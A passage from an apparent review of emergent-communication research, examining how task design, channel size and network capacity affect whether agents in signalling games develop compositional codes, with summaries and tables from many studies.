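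In the second game, the sender saw an image of two handwritten digits, and the receiver had to say which of several classes the pair belonged to. With 100 classes, each pair of digits had its own class, while with ten, each class covered ten pairs. The messages again carried little more information than the class label required, which suggests that the sender worked out the class and sent only that. When the receiver needs only the class, the sender gains nothing by describing each digit separately, as a compositional message would.

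The tendency to minimise entropy may be weaker in other games. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) compared many emergent codes and found a correlation of 0.57 between message entropy and accuracy, but no strict tendency to minimise entropy. Kharitonov and colleagues also used single-symbol messages, which have no parts, so their results explain what information agents leave out better than how they arrange what they include.

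### Discrimination or reconstruction

A reconstruction game prevents many shortcuts because the receiver has to state every attribute. Evidence conflicts on whether this makes the codes more compositional.

Ben Zion and colleagues make the theoretical case for reconstruction. They ask which objects will share a message when a code has fewer messages than objects. In the earlier example of a red square, red circle, green square and green circle, a code with only two messages could group the objects by colour. Another could group them crosswise, so that the red square shares a message with the green circle.

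In a discrimination game with one independently drawn distractor, both codes succeed 75% of the time, because the distractor falls in the target's group in half the rounds and the receiver then has to guess. The best possible loss in this game depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a code that randomly assigns objects to groups of equal size is as good as one that groups them by colour.

Ben Zion and colleagues' reconstruction game uses a squared-distance loss, so the receiver's best answer to a message is the average of all the objects that share it. Suppose squares and circles are 0 and 1 on one axis, and red and green are 0 and 1 on another. If the objects are grouped by colour, the receiver gets the colour exactly right and puts the shape halfway between square and circle, for a loss of 0.5² = 0.25. With the crosswise grouping, which puts red squares with green circles and green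 squares with red circles, the receiver puts both attributes halfway, and the loss is 0.5. Reconstruction therefore favours the code that names an attribute.

This advantage comes from the distance-based loss, which gives partial credit, rather than from reconstruction itself. If the receiver got credit only for the whole object, both codes would succeed half the time. Ben Zion and colleagues note that a reconstruction game that scores only the probability of the right object is equivalent to a discrimination game with every object as a candidate. Their first theorem also has little bearing on games with enough messages for every object to have its own, since a one-to-one code never groups objects. A second theorem covers similar messages as well as identical ones, but it requires further assumptions about the receiver, and their experiments on that point were inconclusive.

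Agents trained on images of objects with different shapes, colours and positions had an average topographic similarity of 0.34 with reconstruction and 0.09 with discrimination among 41 candidates. The discrimination agents picked out the target with 62% accuracy, compared with 32% for the reconstruction agents, so the more compositional code was worse at that task. On images of handwritten digits, where there is less to compose, topographic similarity was almost the same in the two games (0.37 and 0.36).

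The discrimination agents grouped images somewhat by similarity, even though the loss would have allowed random groups. Images that shared a message varied 18% less than they would have in random groups of the same sizes, compared with 48% less for the reconstruction agents. Some of the order in the discrimination agents' codes must therefore come from the networks or the way they learn.

In *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) report the opposite result. Their objects had three attributes with six values each, and messages had three symbols from an alphabet of seven. After ten runs of each game, they concluded that discrimination produced the more compositional codes, perhaps because choosing between a target and a distractor encourages agents to distinguish attributes. However, according to the caption of the supporting graph,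 topographic similarity was higher for reconstruction. They describe the paper as work in progress, and it cannot settle the question while its text and caption disagree.

The reported p-value of about 10⁻²⁹ is implausibly small for ten runs of each game, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. It may come from treating successive points on a training curve as independent.

Guo and colleagues also trained new receivers on each code and tested them in both games, with less ambiguous results. Codes from the reconstruction game worked as well for discrimination as the discrimination game's own codes, but codes from the discrimination game did worse at reconstruction. This fits the other evidence that discrimination lets agents leave information out of their messages.

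Even if the text is right and the caption is wrong, the two studies may not contradict each other. Guo and colleagues' channel had 343 messages for 216 objects, so no two objects had to share a message, and their game had one distractor instead of 40. The case for a distance-based reconstruction loss is stronger when many objects share a message. But a code with a topographic similarity of 0.34 is still far from compositional.

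### Tasks that call for parts

The other way to change the task is to make single attributes worth communicating. Mu and Goodman (2021) did this in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* by replacing the target object with a set of objects. If the targets are a red triangle, a red circle and a red square, their color may be the only attribute that distinguishes them all from the distractors.

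One experiment compared three games that used pictures of coloured shapes. In the ordinary game, all ten targets were copies of one picture. In the set game, the targets were ten different pictures that fit a concept, and both agents saw the same pictures. In the concept game, each agent saw different examples of the concept. The last two games used 312 concepts, including "red", "red triangle", "red or blue" and "not a circle". Messages had up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 14.

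Mu and Goodman then tested all the agents on the ordinary game, which makes the codes easier to compare. Adjusted mutual information in the table measures how closely messages and concepts correspond, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

| Trained on | Accuracy on ordinary game | Adjusted mutual information | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 98% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
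| Set game | 91% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Concept game | 83% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agents trained on the ordinary game used many different messages for different pictures of a red triangle, and their code had no measurable structure in terms of colour and shape. With this code, they scored only 56% on the set game and 50% on the concept game, where guessing would give 50%. Agents trained on sets and concepts had much more structured codes, even for single objects, but identified those objects less accurately.

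The agents in the set and concept games also trained on a wider range of concepts, which might have helped. To isolate the effect of sets, Mu and Goodman varied the number of targets while keeping the type of game the same. Topographic similarity rose with the number of targets, with a rank correlation of 0.39 in the set game and 0.75 in the concept game. The correlation was also positive in both games with photographs of birds.

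Agents may have messages for "red" and "triangle" without combining them to describe a red triangle. Mu and Goodman tested this by training a separate network to predict the message for a combined concept from the messages for its parts. When receivers got the network's predicted messages for combinations it had not seen, they were right 65% of the time in the set game and 70% in the concept game. They were right 56% of the time with the message for the most similar other concept, and about 85% with the sender's own messages. The codes therefore had some reusable structure, but it was irregular. For example, one sender's message for "yellow triangle" combined symbols from "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

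In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022) made attributes matter separately in another way. The sender sees an object and a list of which attributes are relevant. If the object is a red dotted circle and only shape is relevant, the receiver's target can be a circle of any colour and style. The sender therefore has to communicate "circle" in one round, "red circle" in another, and "red dotted circle" in a third.

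Letting attributes be irrelevant increases the number of messages in which each attribute value is useful. With three attributes of four values each, red occurs in 16 of the 64 objects. If any attribute can be irrelevant, red occurs in 25 concepts, one of which is just "red". This is why Ohmer and colleagues connect their results to Nowak and colleagues' theory.

The agents learned the game well and generalised in part to new cases. In a further test, the researchers left certain abstractions out of training, so an agent might have seen a value only alongside other relevant attributes. Accuracy on these was 94% with four attributes of eight values each and 85% with three attributes of 16 values, compared with less than 10% for guessing. In most versions of the game, the agents also used one to three symbols mainly to indicate that something was irrelevant, rather like the phrase "of any colour".

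Scores for compositionality were moderate. Across all versions, topographic similarity averaged 0.42, bag-of-symbols disentanglement 0.41, and positional disentanglement only 0.12, so symbols tended to keep their meaning but not their position. Ohmer and colleagues argue that the game encourages composition, but they infer this from earlier studies in which agents playing ordinary games did not develop compositional codes. This is weaker evidence than Mu and Goodman's direct comparison, especially since Kuciński and colleagues' agents reached 0.79 in an ordinary game. Those agents, however, had far fewer objects to describe and separate outputs for colour and shape.

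A more complicated target does not have the same effect. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages in Multi-entity Referential Games* (Akkerman, Le and Alhama, 2024) used scenes in which two of 50 shapes occupied two cells of a two-by-two grid, such as an eagle at the top left and a rabbit at the bottom right. The agents received either an image or one of four kinds of graph (a network of labelled points and links). Accuracy was often above 70%, even with 20 candidates.

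The agents' codes were moderately compositional, though mostly in a way a person would not expect. With images and three of the four kinds of graph, the messages reflected the shapes' positions more than their identities. They also matched a description of the whole layout better than a description of each shape's position, as if one word meant "top left and bottom right". With the fourth kind of graph, which stored positions as labels on the links, the messages mainly reflected the shapes' identities.

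Using one word for each whole layout is a reasonable solution, since there are only 12 ways to place two different shapes in the grid. A fully compositional code would also need a way to show which shape is in which position, as human languages do with word order or case endings. But the agents never have to communicate the eagle's position without also communicating the rabbit's, so they have no direct reason to separate the two.

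### Teaching the parts first

The most compositional codes come from "Composition through Decomposition" (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026, *CTD*), a method that teaches agents to describe single attributes before combinations of them. In the first step, the targets in each round share exactly one attribute value. For example, a blue circle and a blue square share only their colour. The sender chooses its words from a codebook, a set of vectors that the agents learn during training. In the second step, the agents use the same codebook to describe combinations such as "blue triangle".

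The table compares agents that did both steps with agents that did only the second. The matching score reaches 1 when each word stands for exactly one attribute value.

| Objects | Accuracy, second step only | Accuracy, both steps | Matching score, second step only | Matching score, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Images of coloured shapes | 26% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
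| Images of two digits | 41% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Images of QR codes | 98% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With the lists of attributes, the agents got the same perfect scores without any training on the second step. They had learned 50 words one at a time and could combine them into descriptions of objects. The QR codes contained the same kind of information as the lists, but no visible part of the image corresponded to an attribute. Agents could still communicate about these images, but teaching them single attributes first did not make their code compositional.

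Carmeli and colleagues also reduced the number of targets in the first step from two to one. Accuracy hardly changed, but compositionality fell almost to chance. Because the networks and the channel stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that tasks about one object contribute to non-compositional codes. One blue circle can be identified by any of its properties, or by a mixture of them, whereas a blue circle and a blue square together single out blue.

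### Explaining the structure or building it in

One objection is that these tasks build in the structure they are supposed to explain. If the experimenter rewards agents for communicating "red", it is unsurprising that they develop a word for red. The objection applies most strongly to Carmeli and colleagues, who chose the attribute values, taught them one at a time, gave the codebook as many entries as there were values, and set message length to the number of values in each description. They acknowledge that their method assumes a basic set of concepts, and that agents would ideally find these concepts without supervision.

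The perfect scores depend on the combination of task and channel. Agents that used Gumbel-Softmax or another common discrete channel instead of the codebook did not consistently benefit from the two steps.

The objection is weaker for Mu and Goodman's games. Their agents had over 500,000 possible five-symbol messages for 312 concepts, so they could have used unrelated messages for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" without losing any reward. The task rewarded them for having a message for red, but not for reusing it in other messages. They still partly reused it, and the structure carried over to single objects, although the researchers directly rewarded neither effect. The new abstractions in Ohmer and colleagues' game also arose without direct reward.

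The experimenters decided which parts the agents would learn. If the sets had grouped red squares with green circles, the agents might have developed a word for that category, as Kuciński and colleagues' agents did when they had to report scrambled attributes. Whether this makes the task a poor explanation depends on what it is meant to explain. Mu and Goodman point out that people need to warn their relatives about all lions, including ones nobody has seen yet, not just one particular lion. If human language developed for purposes like this, a game about single objects omits the need to communicate about categories, which was there from the start.

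The task better explains why artificial agents omit attributes from their messages than why they entangle them. In a discrimination game, agents can ignore any attribute they don't need to distinguish the target from the distractors, and in experiments they often do. Chaabouni and colleagues' reconstruction game removed that shortcut by requiring every attribute and scoring each one separately, but the agents still mixed the attributes together across their symbols.

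## How many messages the channel allows

If the channel has at least as many messages as there are objects, agents can give every object its own message and never need to name a colour or a shape. A popular explanation for holistic codes is therefore that agents have too many messages, or too many symbols to build them from. A small vocabulary would force agents to reuse symbols, and one way to reuse a symbol is to give it a stable meaning. Chaabouni and colleagues trace the idea to Nowak and Krakauer (1999).

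The number of available messages cannot by itself explain why agents invent holistic codes. To succeed every time in a reconstruction game, agents need at least one message per object, so any channel big enough for a compositional code is also big enough for a lookup table. Experimenters can restrict the number of symbols instead. With 64 objects and a vocabulary of four symbols, agents need three-symbol messages and have to use each symbol in many of them. But symbols can recur without having a stable meaning, as in the second position of code B, the entangled code for four objects.

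### Three vocabularies for 64 objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested the effect of vocabulary size in a game that requires a conversation. The objects have a colour, a shape and a style (such as dotted or filled), each with four values, which makes 64 objects. Only the answerer sees the object. The questioner has to report two of its attributes in a given order, such as colour and then shape, so there are six possible tasks. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise.

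Kottur and colleagues trained recurrent networks with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects, using three combinations of vocabulary and memory. The agents answered every training question correctly in all three setups. The last two columns show their success on new objects. Guessing would get both values right 6% of the time and at least one right 44%.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Possible pairs of replies | Both values right | At least one right |
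|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 4,096 | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 144 | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 16 | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 symbols each, the agents built a codebook that had no entries for new objects. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the whole object. For a filled red triangle, it sent either 14 then 31 or 40 then 1. The questioner only had to look up the object and report the attributes in its task.

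The agents did not develop a compositional code, even though their vocabularies seem ideal for one. The questioner had 3 symbols, enough to ask about each attribute, and the answerer had 12, enough to name each value. The questioner's first symbol indicated which two attributes the questioner needed, regardless of their order, and its second symbol had no consistent use. The answerer then used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 combinations of values. Its second reply meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol stood for different values in different rounds and tasks.

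This vocabulary was small but still large enough for a codebook, because it allowed 144 pairs of replies, more than twice the number needed to give each of the 64 objects its own. Besides the arbitrary replies, the low score on new objects probably had a second cause, which is that the answerer had apparently not learned to ignore the attribute the questioner didn't need. Any two values, such as red and triangle, occur together in four objects, so the agents had probably seen nearly every such pair in training, and a table with one entry per pair could have handled most of the new objects.

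In the last setting, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and reset its internal state after each round, so it could not tell the first question from the second. The agents now developed a compositional code. The questioner used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The answerer's symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to X and triangle in reply to Y. Most of the remaining errors on new objects came from the answerer, which gave the wrong value for the right attribute.

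### Vocabulary or memory?

The vocabulary and the memory both changed between the 38.5% and 74.4% results, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Working through the possible codes suggests that the combination matters.

Suppose that a pair of agents with four answer symbols and no memory succeeds on all 64 objects, and that the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given pair of attributes. When the questioner needs colour and shape, the two replies can form 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, exactly the number of colour and shape combinations to distinguish, so neither reply can depend on style. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs of attributes.

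Without memory, the answerer gives the same reply whenever it gets the same question, so the questioner has to ask two different ones. It has only three questions, and each pair of attributes needs its own combination of two, so every question is used for two pairs. If a question is used for both colour-and-shape and colour-and-style, the reply cannot depend on style or on shape. It must therefore give the colour, which is why only a compositional code always works.

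Relaxing either restriction makes other codes possible again. If the answerer had four symbols and a memory, it could learn from the first question which attributes matter, then use its 16 pairs of replies in any arrangement. An answerer with 64 symbols could name the whole object in a single reply, even without memory.

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, ran the missing combinations. They also made the test harder by holding out every object with certain pairs of values, such as all the green dotted ones. Kottur and colleagues had held out random objects, a test that agents can pass with a partly compositional code. For example, agents with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" can describe a new filled red triangle without having a word for red. Cogswell and colleagues repeated each experiment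 16 times, with different starting weights and different held-out pairs, because they found that results varied considerably between runs, which Kottur and colleagues had not reported.

The small vocabulary without memory again gave the best results overall. But for pairs of agents that trained only with each other, removing the memory made no difference at either vocabulary size, which suggests that the smaller vocabulary contributed more to the improvement than removing the memory did.

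This seems to conflict with the reasoning above, which implies that a small vocabulary should not be enough, but that reasoning applies only to pairs of agents that never fail. Kottur and colleagues pushed their agents towards perfect training scores by drawing 80% of the training rounds from objects the agents were getting wrong. Cogswell and colleagues did not do this, so their pairs may not have reached a code that always worked.

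### When separate parts do not fit

A channel can also be too small for a compositional code while still having a message for every object. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five shapes and five colours. If the messages are strings of bits, five bits are enough to number all 25 objects, because 2⁵ = 32. A compositional code needs six bits, three for the shape and three for the colour, because two bits can distinguish only four values.

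The extra bit is due to rounding up. Three bits can distinguish eight shapes, so with five shapes three of the patterns are unused, and the same happens with the colours. A code for whole objects rounds up only once. The table shows the effect in games with different numbers of attributes and values.

| Attributes × values | Objects | Bits to number every object | Bits to code each attribute separately |
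|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 × 6 | 216 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 × 8 | 4,096 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 24 |

The gap depends on both the alphabet and the number of objects. With an alphabet of five symbols, holistic and compositional codes for the 25 objects both need two symbols per message. The comparison also assumes a channel without noise, since noise gives the sender another use for spare messages. Resnick and colleagues used the game in the last row in their experiments, and perfectly compositional codes appeared only when the channel had 24 bits.

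Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, used the two middle rows to compare a channel that can hold a compositional code with one that cannot. The sender was the language model GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models were frozen, meaning their weights never changed, so each agent learned only through its prompt. The prompt contained written instructions, the rule the agent had most recently adopted and a record of 19 earlier rounds. A third model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of one agent's scored rounds and proposed better instructions for it. Neither agent saw the other's instructions.

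The objects were strings of letters, with each position acting as an attribute, and the messages were strings built from two symbols. In the game with 4,096 objects, the receiver chose among eight candidates. The agents developed a positional code, in which each letter of the object had its own block of three symbols. They were right 90.6% of the time on new objects, even without the record of earlier rounds. Guessing would give 12.5%, and a receiver that knew no code but matched repeated blocks in the message to repeated letters in the candidates would get 58.9%. Positional disentanglement was 0.85, and the sender used a letter's usual block 95% of the time.

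In the game with 216 objects, each object had three letters, with six possible letters in each position. The sender had eight binary symbols, enough for 256 messages, and the receiver chose among 20 candidates. Giving each letter its own block of symbols would take nine symbols, because distinguishing six letters takes three. Blocks of varying length would not help, because at least one letter in each position would still need three symbols, and an object combining those letters would need nine. Even a single letter could not have its own block, because that would leave five symbols, or 32 messages, for the 36 combinations of the other two letters.

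In the successful runs, the agents used a place-value code instead. They treated the letters x, z, j, k, q and b as the digits 0 to 5 and read each object as a number in base six. The object kbq is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142. In binary, 142 is 10001110, which the sender wrote as wpppwwwp, using w for 1 and p for 0. Changing the first letter from k to q gives 178, or 10110010, which changes four of the eight symbols.

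The place-value code is entangled because most symbols depend on more than one letter. Although the code is completely regular, even a perfect version for these objects has a topographic similarity of only 0.18 and a positional disentanglement of 0.33.

The agents found this code much harder to establish. With the set-up that had worked for the larger game, their best accuracy on new objects was 11.2%, compared with 5% for guessing. The receiver scored 96.8% when Anand and colleagues gave it the sender's rule, so it could apply the rule but had trouble working it out. A successful round in the positional code can show the receiver the blocks for up to four letters, which it can use straight away, while one in the place-value code shows only that one number matches one object. Even a receiver that knew to look for a place-value rule would typically need about three successes to identify it,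 and the record of 19 rounds contained only 1.2 successes on average. The sender also kept using the same message for different objects.

Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's record for longer, and trained the sender before the receiver. With the penalty, the sender settled on a base-six rule in four of seven attempts. Ten runs went on to train the receiver with Claude Opus 4.8 proposing its instructions. One succeeded, with 87.8% accuracy on new objects, and the other nine averaged 14.1%. In one of the nine, the receiver's instructions treated the message as an imperfect positional code, split into blocks of three, three and two symbols. All four runs succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the instructions, but they all started from the same trained sender.

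The two games differed in whether the attributes fitted into separate blocks. The number of spare messages does not explain why they produced different codes, since the game with the positional code had exactly as many messages as objects, while the other had 40 to spare.

Small networks trained from scratch might not find a place-value code. Language models already know about binary numbers and number bases, and Anand and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the structure came from that knowledge.

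### Penalising large vocabularies

A small vocabulary can also make training harder. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained agents that move around a simulated two-dimensional space and tell each other what to do, such as going to the green landmark. The agents could use up to 20 symbols. When Mordatch and Abbeel tried a lower limit, training got stuck on codes that merged different concepts.

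They therefore kept the limit at 20 and added a penalty for rare symbols. If the agents have used symbol k a total of nₖ times, out of n symbols altogether, the penalty treats its probability as

p(k) = nₖ / (α + n − 1),

where α is a constant that allows for new symbols. Each time an agent uses the symbol, the reward changes by log p(k). A symbol that makes up half of all use so far costs about 0.7, and one that makes up 1% costs about 4.6. Common symbols therefore become more common and rare ones die out. The agents tried many symbols early in training and later settled on a smaller set, with separate symbols for actions, landmarks and other agents.

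Mordatch and Abbeel credit the penalty with part of this result, but the penalty alone does not favour separate words. Their largest setting had three agents, three actions and three landmarks, for 27 possible instructions. If all are equally common, the penalty per instruction would be log 27, or about 3.3, with a symbol for each instruction, and 3 × log 9, or about 6.6, with three words from a vocabulary of nine. The agents had at most 20 symbols, so they could not give each instruction its own, but they could still have used arbitrary sequences of symbols.

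The other cause that Mordatch and Abbeel identify, training the agents on simple and complicated situations together, may explain more. When only one action was possible, an agent needed to communicate only the landmark, so it developed a word for the landmark that it could reuse in longer instructions. Mu and Goodman's agents got the same benefit from having to communicate about categories.

### Channels with room to spare

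In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues found that larger channels did not make agents worse at describing new objects. Across all their reconstruction games, channel size had a weak positive correlation (0.14) with accuracy on new objects. This contradicts Kottur and colleagues and is evidence against excess messages being the main cause of holistic codes. With large sets of objects, agents needed spare messages to learn the game at all.

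Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement fell as the channel allowed more messages. Chaabouni and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the measures, which they think should not depend much on the channel. The drop could also mean that the codes really were less compositional.

Agents often use more symbols when more are available. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), ordinary speakers and listeners regularly used about 30 symbols when they had 35, and 64 when they had 500. The larger vocabulary made them less likely to agree on a symbol for the same thing. With very small vocabularies, they agreed strongly but could not express all the distinctions the task required.

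Two channels that allow the same number of messages can also have different effects. Twelve binary symbols and two symbols from an alphabet of 64 both give 4,096 messages, but each symbol from the larger alphabet can carry much more of the description. Denamganaï and Walker varied length and vocabulary separately in their discrimination game, up to 20 symbols per message and a vocabulary of 100. Longer messages improved both topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects, while larger vocabularies made both worse. One possible reason is that their smallest set had 64 objects, so a vocabulary of 100 was enough to give each object its own symbol.

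Vocabulary size can have only a small effect, however. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents exchanged symbols while foraging together, typically for five or six time steps. Over five steps, a vocabulary of 4 symbols allows about 1,000 possible messages, and a vocabulary of 32 allows about 34 million. Average topographic similarity was 0.31 with 4 symbols, 0.35 with 8, 0.31 with 16 and 0.25 with 32.

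*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) compared channels of different sizes and shapes. Each sender watched a video of a ball that slid down a ramp and bounced. The receiver got messages about two balls and had to say which was bouncier and which had more friction. Each property had five values, giving 25 combinations. Kaszyński counted a run as compositional if it scored above 0.4 on a variant of positional disentanglement.

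| Message | Possible messages | Compositional runs | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol from 25 | 25 | 0 of 20 | 71% |
| Two symbols from 5 | 25 | 43 of 80 | 77% |
| Four symbols from 5 | 625 | 7 of 20 | 87% |

A one-symbol message has no parts, so none of the one-symbol codes could be compositional. With two symbols and the same number of possible messages, about half of the runs were compositional. With 25 times as many messages, the share of compositional runs was 35% instead of 54%, but the larger channel had only 20 runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents using the larger channel were clearly more accurate on new combinations.

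Kaszyński then divided each video among four senders, each with two symbols. All 80 runs produced almost perfectly compositional codes, although the receiver now got eight symbols per video. Kaszyński attributes this to the number of senders, not the size of the channel. The run with four symbols was meant as a control for channel size, but it had only half as many symbols as the four senders together, so it doesn't fully rule out channel size as the cause. The result does show that agents can develop compositional codes even when the channel allows far more messages than they need.

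Channel size therefore matters most at the extremes. If too few messages are available, they can't be built from separate parts. A very small vocabulary can also help rule out non-compositional codes, as it did for Kottur and colleagues' memoryless answerer. Between these limits, the number of messages poorly predicts the kind of code agents will invent.

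## How much the agents can memorise

A channel with spare messages makes a holistic code possible, but the agents also have to store it as a table with one entry per object. With five shapes and five colours, the table has 25 entries, while a compositional code needs only ten words, one for each shape and colour. With six attributes of ten values each, the table has a million entries and the compositional code has 60 words. Resnick and colleagues therefore proposed that agents invent holistic codes because they have more memory than they need. If a network were too small to store the table, it would have to name the attributes separately.

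*Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language* (2022) restates the proposal as a hypothesis with two limits on network capacity. Below the lower limit, a network cannot hold even the rules of a compositional code, so it fails. Above the upper limit, it can memorise a message for every object, and does so. Compositional codes should appear between these limits.

Similarly, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) point out in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* that people in a large group cannot remember every partner's private expressions, which pushes the group towards a more regular shared language. Neural networks usually have enough parameters to memorise all these expressions. Galke and colleagues suggest this is one reason neural agents' codes differ from human languages.

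The saving also depends on how an agent organises its memory. An urn learner that keeps a separate urn for each message needs as many urns for a compositional code as for a holistic one.

### Networks with 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters

Resnick and colleagues tested their proposal in a reconstruction game where each object had six attributes, with ten possible values each. The sender and receiver were LSTMs, and the messages had 19 to 25 bits. Together, the two networks had about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents for each combination of network size and message length. To test generalisation, they chose two values of different attributes and excluded every object that had both from the training set. They used these objects for validation, and chose another two values in the same way for the final test.

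They also introduced a measure of compositionality called residual entropy. It assigns each symbol in the message to one attribute and measures how uncertain each attribute remains for someone who sees only the symbols assigned to it:

residual entropy = min over assignments of (1/k) · Σᵢ H(aᵢ | s[pᵢ]) / H(aᵢ).

Here k is the number of attributes, s[pᵢ] is the group of symbols assigned to attribute aᵢ, and the minimum corresponds to the assignment that leaves the least uncertainty. Unlike the other measures, this measure gives a compositional code the lowest score. Code A, the compositional code for four objects, scores 0 because the first symbol determines the shape and the second determines the colour. Code B, the entangled one, scores 0.5 because only the shape can be read from a single symbol. Assigning both symbols to the colour would determine the colour but leave none for the shape.

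With 24-bit messages, every network size except the smallest produced a perfectly compositional code in at least one of its ten runs. Larger networks could also solve the game with fewer bits, which requires a non-compositional code because a compositional one needs all 24. Resnick and colleagues concluded that compositional codes need less capacity than non-compositional ones.

This is only indirect evidence about holistic codes. With 22 bits or more, nearly all the larger networks also handled objects they had never seen, so the codes that fitted into 22 or 23 bits must have been entangled codes rather than memorised tables. Entangled codes may need more parameters because they pack the attributes more tightly, as in the place-value code that Anand and colleagues' language models had difficulty establishing.

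One pair of agents with 971,400 parameters and 24-bit messages memorised its training objects. It got all of them right but none of the validation objects, and its code was not compositional. A run with 23-bit messages also overfitted, but such cases were rare. Resnick and colleagues had expected networks above a certain size to memorise routinely, but they found no such threshold up to 1.5 million parameters, or up to 1.7 million in a smaller game with four attributes.

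Size mattered more among the smaller networks. Some runs with 365,800 parameters or fewer did not generalise fully, even when the messages had 22 bits or more. Shrinking the networks therefore made them generalise less reliably, and there was no sign that it made their codes compositional rather than holistic.

Resnick and colleagues suggest that they found no upper limit because even their largest networks may have been too small to memorise the whole table, or because this kind of network may tend to learn compositional codes. They estimate that the number of parameters each agent needs for memorising grows in proportion to the number of bits in the table. A table of a million 24-bit messages contains 24 million bits, far more than the number of parameters in the largest networks. But in the game with four attributes, the table of 10,000 16-bit messages contains only 160,000 bits, and each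 agent in the largest pair had about five times that many parameters. Lack of space is therefore a less convincing explanation for the smaller game, although nobody knows exactly how many parameters a network needs for each bit.

Resnick and colleagues predicted that compositionality depends on a range of capacity, but they found evidence only for the lower limit and call the upper limit an open question. Galke and colleagues report this result correctly and propose the upper limit as a hypothesis. Others cite the study as if it had found both limits. For example, Wu and Xiao (2026) write in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* that it showed compositionality to depend on a specific range of capacity, above which agents can memorise.

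### Later tests of network size

The best evidence that agents' size affects the structure of their code comes from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, which found irregular codes that still generalised. Conklin trained 20 pairs of agents at each hidden-layer size: 250, 500 and 800 units. In the table, irregularity is the combined score for synonymy, ambiguity, free word order and entanglement. The early irregularity value comes from the least regular code in the first ten epochs, and the other columns describe the code that generalised best.

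| Hidden units | Accuracy on unusual new sentences | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Irregularity, early | Irregularity, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 73% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 82% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 800 | 81% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Agents of all three sizes started with similarly irregular codes. The smaller agents then made theirs much more regular, while the largest changed theirs only a little. Network size correlated with each of the four kinds of irregularity, with coefficients between 0.67 and 0.69. But size did not correlate significantly with accuracy on unusual sentences, so the more regular codes did not work better for new combinations.

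Conklin thinks the larger networks in Resnick and colleagues' study also developed more variable codes, and that residual entropy made these codes look non-compositional. The two studies still differ in how much network size mattered, possibly because Conklin's agents had far more messages available for each meaning. They had about 309 million possible messages for 15,625 sentences, or nearly 20,000 per sentence, whereas a 24-bit channel allows only about 17 messages for each of a million objects. Large networks may need as many spare messages as Conklin's had before they develop many ways of expressing the same thing.

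In Conklin's result, irregularity rose gradually with network size, so it is not evidence that the small agents ran out of memory. If a storage limit were the cause, codes should change sharply at the size where the table no longer fits. A small network's code may instead be more regular because its weights overlap more, so learning a message for one sentence has more effect on the messages for others.

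Other experiments suggest that the number of objects matters more than the size of the network. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game with 100 objects, smaller networks also failed, including some with a single layer of 100 units. With 10,000 objects, even networks with two layers of 500 units did not overfit. The small networks probably still had far more capacity than they needed to memorise everything. A GRU with 100 units has 30,000 weights just for the connections between those units, while a table that numbers 100 objects takes fewer than 700 bits.

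Research outside signalling games supports this. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) tested networks on SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. Larger networks tended to overfit and do worse on new combinations, but this effect was weaker when the training data contained more basic words. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that increasing both the data and the size of the network led to compositional generalisation. Spare capacity therefore seems to do the most harm when there are few training examples. Resnick and colleagues likewise suspect that their large number of examples almost forced the agents to generalise.

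Auersperger and Pecina found that making a receiver smaller can also help it use a compositional code that they had written by hand. In the full game, where the agents had to invent the code, they tried several smaller sizes of the standard agents, but none matched the accuracy of their agents with attention, even on ordinary new objects. Structure can also change while size stays the same. In *Emergent Communication*, agents with a fixed 128 units developed more structured codes when the researchers stopped the receiver from overfitting.

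### Language models with different kinds of memory

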